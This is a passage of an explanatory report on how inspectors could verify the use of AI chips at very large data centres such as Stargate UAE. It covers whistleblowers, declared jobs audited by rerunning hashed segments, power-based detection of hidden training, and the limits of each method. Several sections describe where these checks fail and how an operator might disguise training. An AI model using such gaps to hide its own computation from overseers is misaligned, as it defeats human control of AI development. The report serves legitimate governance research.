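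Baker and colleagues reported that in early 2025 most of the open research problems were receiving little or no attention. They knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for tamper-resistant devices of this kind. They recommend running pilots, then having leading security experts try to break the equipment, and only then mass-producing it.

### What employees know

The last three layers rely on people, and governments could use them almost immediately.

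A whistleblower programme relies on a large violation involving many people, at least one of whom will report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest sending employees on regular visits to an office run by the inspectors, so that the employer cannot tell who reported something. Rewards can help. The US securities regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

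Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, which depends on people finding it hard to lie consistently. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the operator's cooperation, but other governments may find the agencies' conclusions hard to verify. All three methods become weaker if only a few loyal people know about the violation, or if AI does more of the work.

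At a rented data centre, the tenant's engineers know what they are training, but they may be in China, beyond the reach of an American reward programme. The operator's sales staff are easier to interview and may know who is really paying. Interviews and rewards therefore seem better suited to identifying the customer than to finding out what the chips compute.

### Declaring a job and rerunning part of it

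The central procedure resembles a tax audit, in which the operator keeps detailed records and the inspector examines a few of them closely:

1. The operator declares each job, including its code, data, starting model and use of chips.
2. During training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages. For a model that answers users, it saves requests and answers.
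3. The operator gives the inspector a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The records themselves stay with the operator.
4. The inspector chooses segments of the work at random, after receiving the hashes.
5. The operator loads those segments onto a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the inspector runs and the operator guards against leaks.
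6. The inspector reruns each segment and compares the result with the record.
7. The inspector adds up the declared work and compares it with the site's measured total.

Yonadav Shavit proposed this kind of monitoring for large training runs in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* The idea of rerunning segments came from a 2021 technique called proof-of-learning. Shavit's proposal relied on chips that log their own activity. Baker and colleagues add a version that uses outside sensors and extend the reruns from training to inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Researchers have since developed extra tests to catch false records that still reproduce correctly, such as checking whether a model has memorised the data supposedly used most recently to train it.

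Others have adapted the procedure for ordinary commercial and scientific use. In *OVIG* (2026), a customer hires a company to train a model, and the company receives its money only if every sampled segment passes. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a similar scheme for scientists who want to verify each other's training runs. It chooses the sample using a random number generated only after the scientist has committed to the records, so nobody can know beforehand which segments the verifier will check.

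A rerun may not match exactly even when the operator is honest, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues think engineers can make inference exactly repeatable, for example by doing the calculations in whole numbers and keeping requests in the same batches. For training, an inspector would probably have to allow small differences. Random memory errors should rarely matter, because at the rates Baker and colleagues cite, 500,000 chips would have at most a few dozen in three months.

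G42's announced token count would be a declaration of this sort, which an inspector could test with reruns.

### How much an inspector has to rerun

Suppose 5,000 of the 500,000 chips at Stargate UAE spent three months, or about 2,190 hours, on an undeclared job. The job would use 11 million of the site's 1.1 billion available chip-hours, or 1%. The operator's accounts would have to either omit those 11 million chip-hours or include false records for them. Reruns can expose false records, but only a measurement of the site's total computation can expose an omission.

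If 1% of the recorded work is false, the arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. The inspector needs 299 random segments for a 95% chance of choosing at least one false one. The computing power required depends on the length of each segment:

chip-hours to rerun ≈ (3 ÷ false share) × chip-hours per segment

With segments of 1,000 chip-hours, and assuming that every false segment fails when rerun:

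| Chips on the undeclared job | Share of the site | Segments to rerun | Chip-hours to rerun | Chips needed for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 299 | 0.3 million | 137 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 million | 1,370 |
| 200 | 0.04% | 7,488 | 7.5 million | 3,420 |

An inspector could therefore check for the largest of these jobs with two racks of 72 chips. But a training run on 50,000 chips uses 1,000 chip-hours every 72 seconds, and saving the model that often would take a lot of storage and could slow the work. If the operator saved it hourly, each segment would be 50 times as long and the inspector would need about 6,800 chips. *SciCheck* reduces the storage by drawing the sample at intervals during the run. After each draw, the scientist can delete the segments that the verifier didn't choose.

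Finding a job at BIS's threshold is much less practical, because the inspector would need 17 times as many chips as the job used. The inspector would do better to concentrate on tenants that claim the recommender exemption. If a tenant with 1,000 chips uses 300 of them to train a language model for 12 hours a day, the training takes 15% of its computing time, and rerunning 19 segments gives a 95% chance of finding it. Nine chips could do that in three months.

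A rerun would show that the tenant had trained a language model, but not that a Chinese company owned the tenant. The operator's duty to know its customers has to include checking who owns them.

### Adding up the total

Measuring the total is harder than rerunning the sample. One of the methods Baker and colleagues describe converts declared work into the chip time it should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

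Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. A GB200 chip can perform about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour on 16-bit numbers. Suppose an operator honestly declares a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations that achieved 40% utilisation:

4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 111 million chip-hours

If the inspector thinks a competent operator would have reached 50%, the declared run accounts for only 89 million chip-hours. The remaining 22 million would keep 10,000 chips busy for three months, twice as many as the undeclared job in the example used. The inspector must either investigate an honest operator or accept a gap large enough to contain that job.

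Baker and colleagues propose narrowing the gap by modelling each job in more detail, comparing its power pattern with the expected one, and helping operators to run their jobs more efficiently. They accept that sensors will leave significant margins of error. Even a small percentage is a lot of computing at a very large site. At Stargate UAE, for example, 2% is 10,000 chips.

### Experiments on recognising workloads

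Several recent experiments have tested whether measurements can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Training has a recognisable rhythm because the chips repeatedly process a batch of data and then update the model. Across a large cluster, they also pause about once a second to exchange results. Inference is less regular because users' requests keep changing.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cable to avoid trusting software under the operator's control.

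Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to record the chip while it was idle or doing permitted inference. The detector was given no examples of training and raised an alarm when later readings looked different from those recordings. This is closer to what an inspector with a list of declared jobs would do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the readings of a single power meter for a whole building and looked for the repeating pattern of one large training run.

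| Experiment | Hardware | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia models, at most 8 chips per machine | 1,404 runs, read once a second | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work, on AI models new to the classifier |
| Kimpson and colleagues | None (simulation) | Five-minute power traces for a whole data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
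| Kimpson | One H200 running a small model | 23.4 hours of current readings | All 188 scored periods of undeclared training detected, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

All four teams also tested operators who tried to disguise training, and detection stayed high in most cases but fell in some.

None of these experiments took measurements at a large site. The biggest machine had eight chips, and Stargate UAE would have more than 60,000 times as many. There seems to be no comparable published experiment that classifies work from network traffic.

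A false alarm rate that is tolerable on one chip would be unmanageable on 500,000. If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the rate Kimpson found, inspectors would receive about 57,000 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true figure could be very different, but even a rate a thousand times lower would mean 57 an hour. Inspectors could combine readings from neighbouring chips, since a large training run would set off many alarms at once.

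One meter for the whole site avoids this problem but is less sensitive to small jobs. With a reading every five minutes and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would produce about three false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate. However, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that one job accounted for 90% of the AI computing power, so their result doesn't show that a meter could detect a tenant using 1% of a campus while OpenAI trained a model there.

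Even a perfect classification of jobs as training or inference would not show whether they qualify for the recommender exemption. A retailer also has to train its recommender system, so an inspector would have to tell permitted training from prohibited training. Baker and colleagues treat simple classification as a supplement because companies increasingly use inference to generate training data, which makes the labels a weaker guide to a job's purpose. Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart physically, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

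### Scher and Thiergart's alternatives

Scher and Thiergart published a longer list of mechanisms in 2024. It overlaps heavily with Baker's, since both include inspectors, cameras, security features in chips, external devices, reruns and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found up to a hundred measures in a single proposal.

Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on physical access. They argue that inspectors inside the building can often make up for technology that does not exist yet, and they expect most of the technical methods to need years of research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), therefore starts with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips. BIS would need outside auditors to staff even one large campus this way.

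Their list also includes measures that limit what chips can do, some of which Koopmanschap and Barten did not find in Baker's plan. Restricting the connections between groups of chips may be the most useful of these for a large data centre. In one version, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the site. The outside connection is fast enough to receive questions and send text, but too slow for the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs.

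Stargate UAE would divide into about 3,900 such groups of 128 chips. An inspector would then have to verify the cables and switches, which change less often than the software. The operator could no longer move chips between inference and large training runs, so the arrangement would suit halls that it intended to use only for inference. It would not restrict smaller models that fit within 128 chips.

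### Tenants and trade secrets

To rerun a job, an inspector needs the tenant's code, data and model, which may be the most valuable things the tenant owns. Tenants may also compete with each other, and some may work for governments.

Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, in which the inspector supplies and runs the computers while the data centre operator controls everything that leaves the building and supervises the people working there. The result can be as short as "pass" or "fail", which reveals very little about a model. They suggest that sensors have a simple, open design that both sides can examine and no internet connection, and that some be dismantled at random to check for hidden functions.

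These precautions seem reasonable, but they require both sides to trust the same building and equipment, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They would be much easier to organise at a site where OpenAI is the only tenant than at one with 200 tenants, where each company might also want its own assurances before handing anything over.

Users' requests raise a separate problem because they may contain medical records or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the requests for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own. Storage costs about 0.01% as much as processing the data with a large model.

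They would also let customers with small amounts of data vouch for it themselves, subject to spot checks on who those customers are. They reason that a large violation would require an implausible number of small customers to collude. This reasoning works for a treaty on frontier AI, but not for the BIS rule, under which a single customer with just over 200 chips can be enough for a violation.

### Repairs and changing workloads

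Baker and colleagues say little about constant repairs. If every chip at a 1 GW site had its own sensor, then at the failure rate assumed earlier, someone would have to refit, test and reseal nearly 70 sensors a day while the inspector watched or a camera recorded the work.

Faults also disturb the measurements. Each step of a training run waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating part can delay thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which such problems slowed training by tens of per cent, for periods of tens of seconds to hours. An inspector who compared declared work with chip time would see the same shortfall whether the cause was a bad cable or an undeclared job. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues generally recommend asking for an explanation first, then increasing sampling in the suspicious area. Repair logs would help if the operator recorded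 each fault as it happened.

At sites that mix training and inference, reruns have an advantage over classification because an inspector can check segments of both kinds of work against their records, without having to recognise the work from its power draw. But the operator would have to declare every change of use. A cluster might answer customers' queries in the morning, generate practice problems for a new model in the afternoon and train the model on them overnight.

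### Fitting the devices

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that precise measurements might require a sensor or network tap for every chip, and therefore millions of devices worldwide. They suggest one per rack where larger errors are acceptable. If each took 15 minutes to install, the work at Stargate UAE would compare as follows:

| | One per chip | One per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 500,000 | 6,900 |
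| Installation time | 125,000 hours | 1,700 hours |
| Cost at $200 each | $100 million | $1.4 million |

The $200 figure is an illustration, and a fast network tap could cost far more. Even $100 million would be 0.3% of the project's budget, so the price of simple sensors is probably not the main obstacle. Labour is more of a problem, since 125,000 hours would occupy 70 people for a year. Manufacturers could avoid most of that work by building the sensors into new racks, and nearly all the racks for Abu Dhabi have yet to arrive.

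Another option is to monitor the site's outside connections instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. A campus has far fewer external connections than racks, and technicians could replace chips without touching the gateway. The design is still a schematic, and the inspector would have to make sure that no other connection leaves the building.
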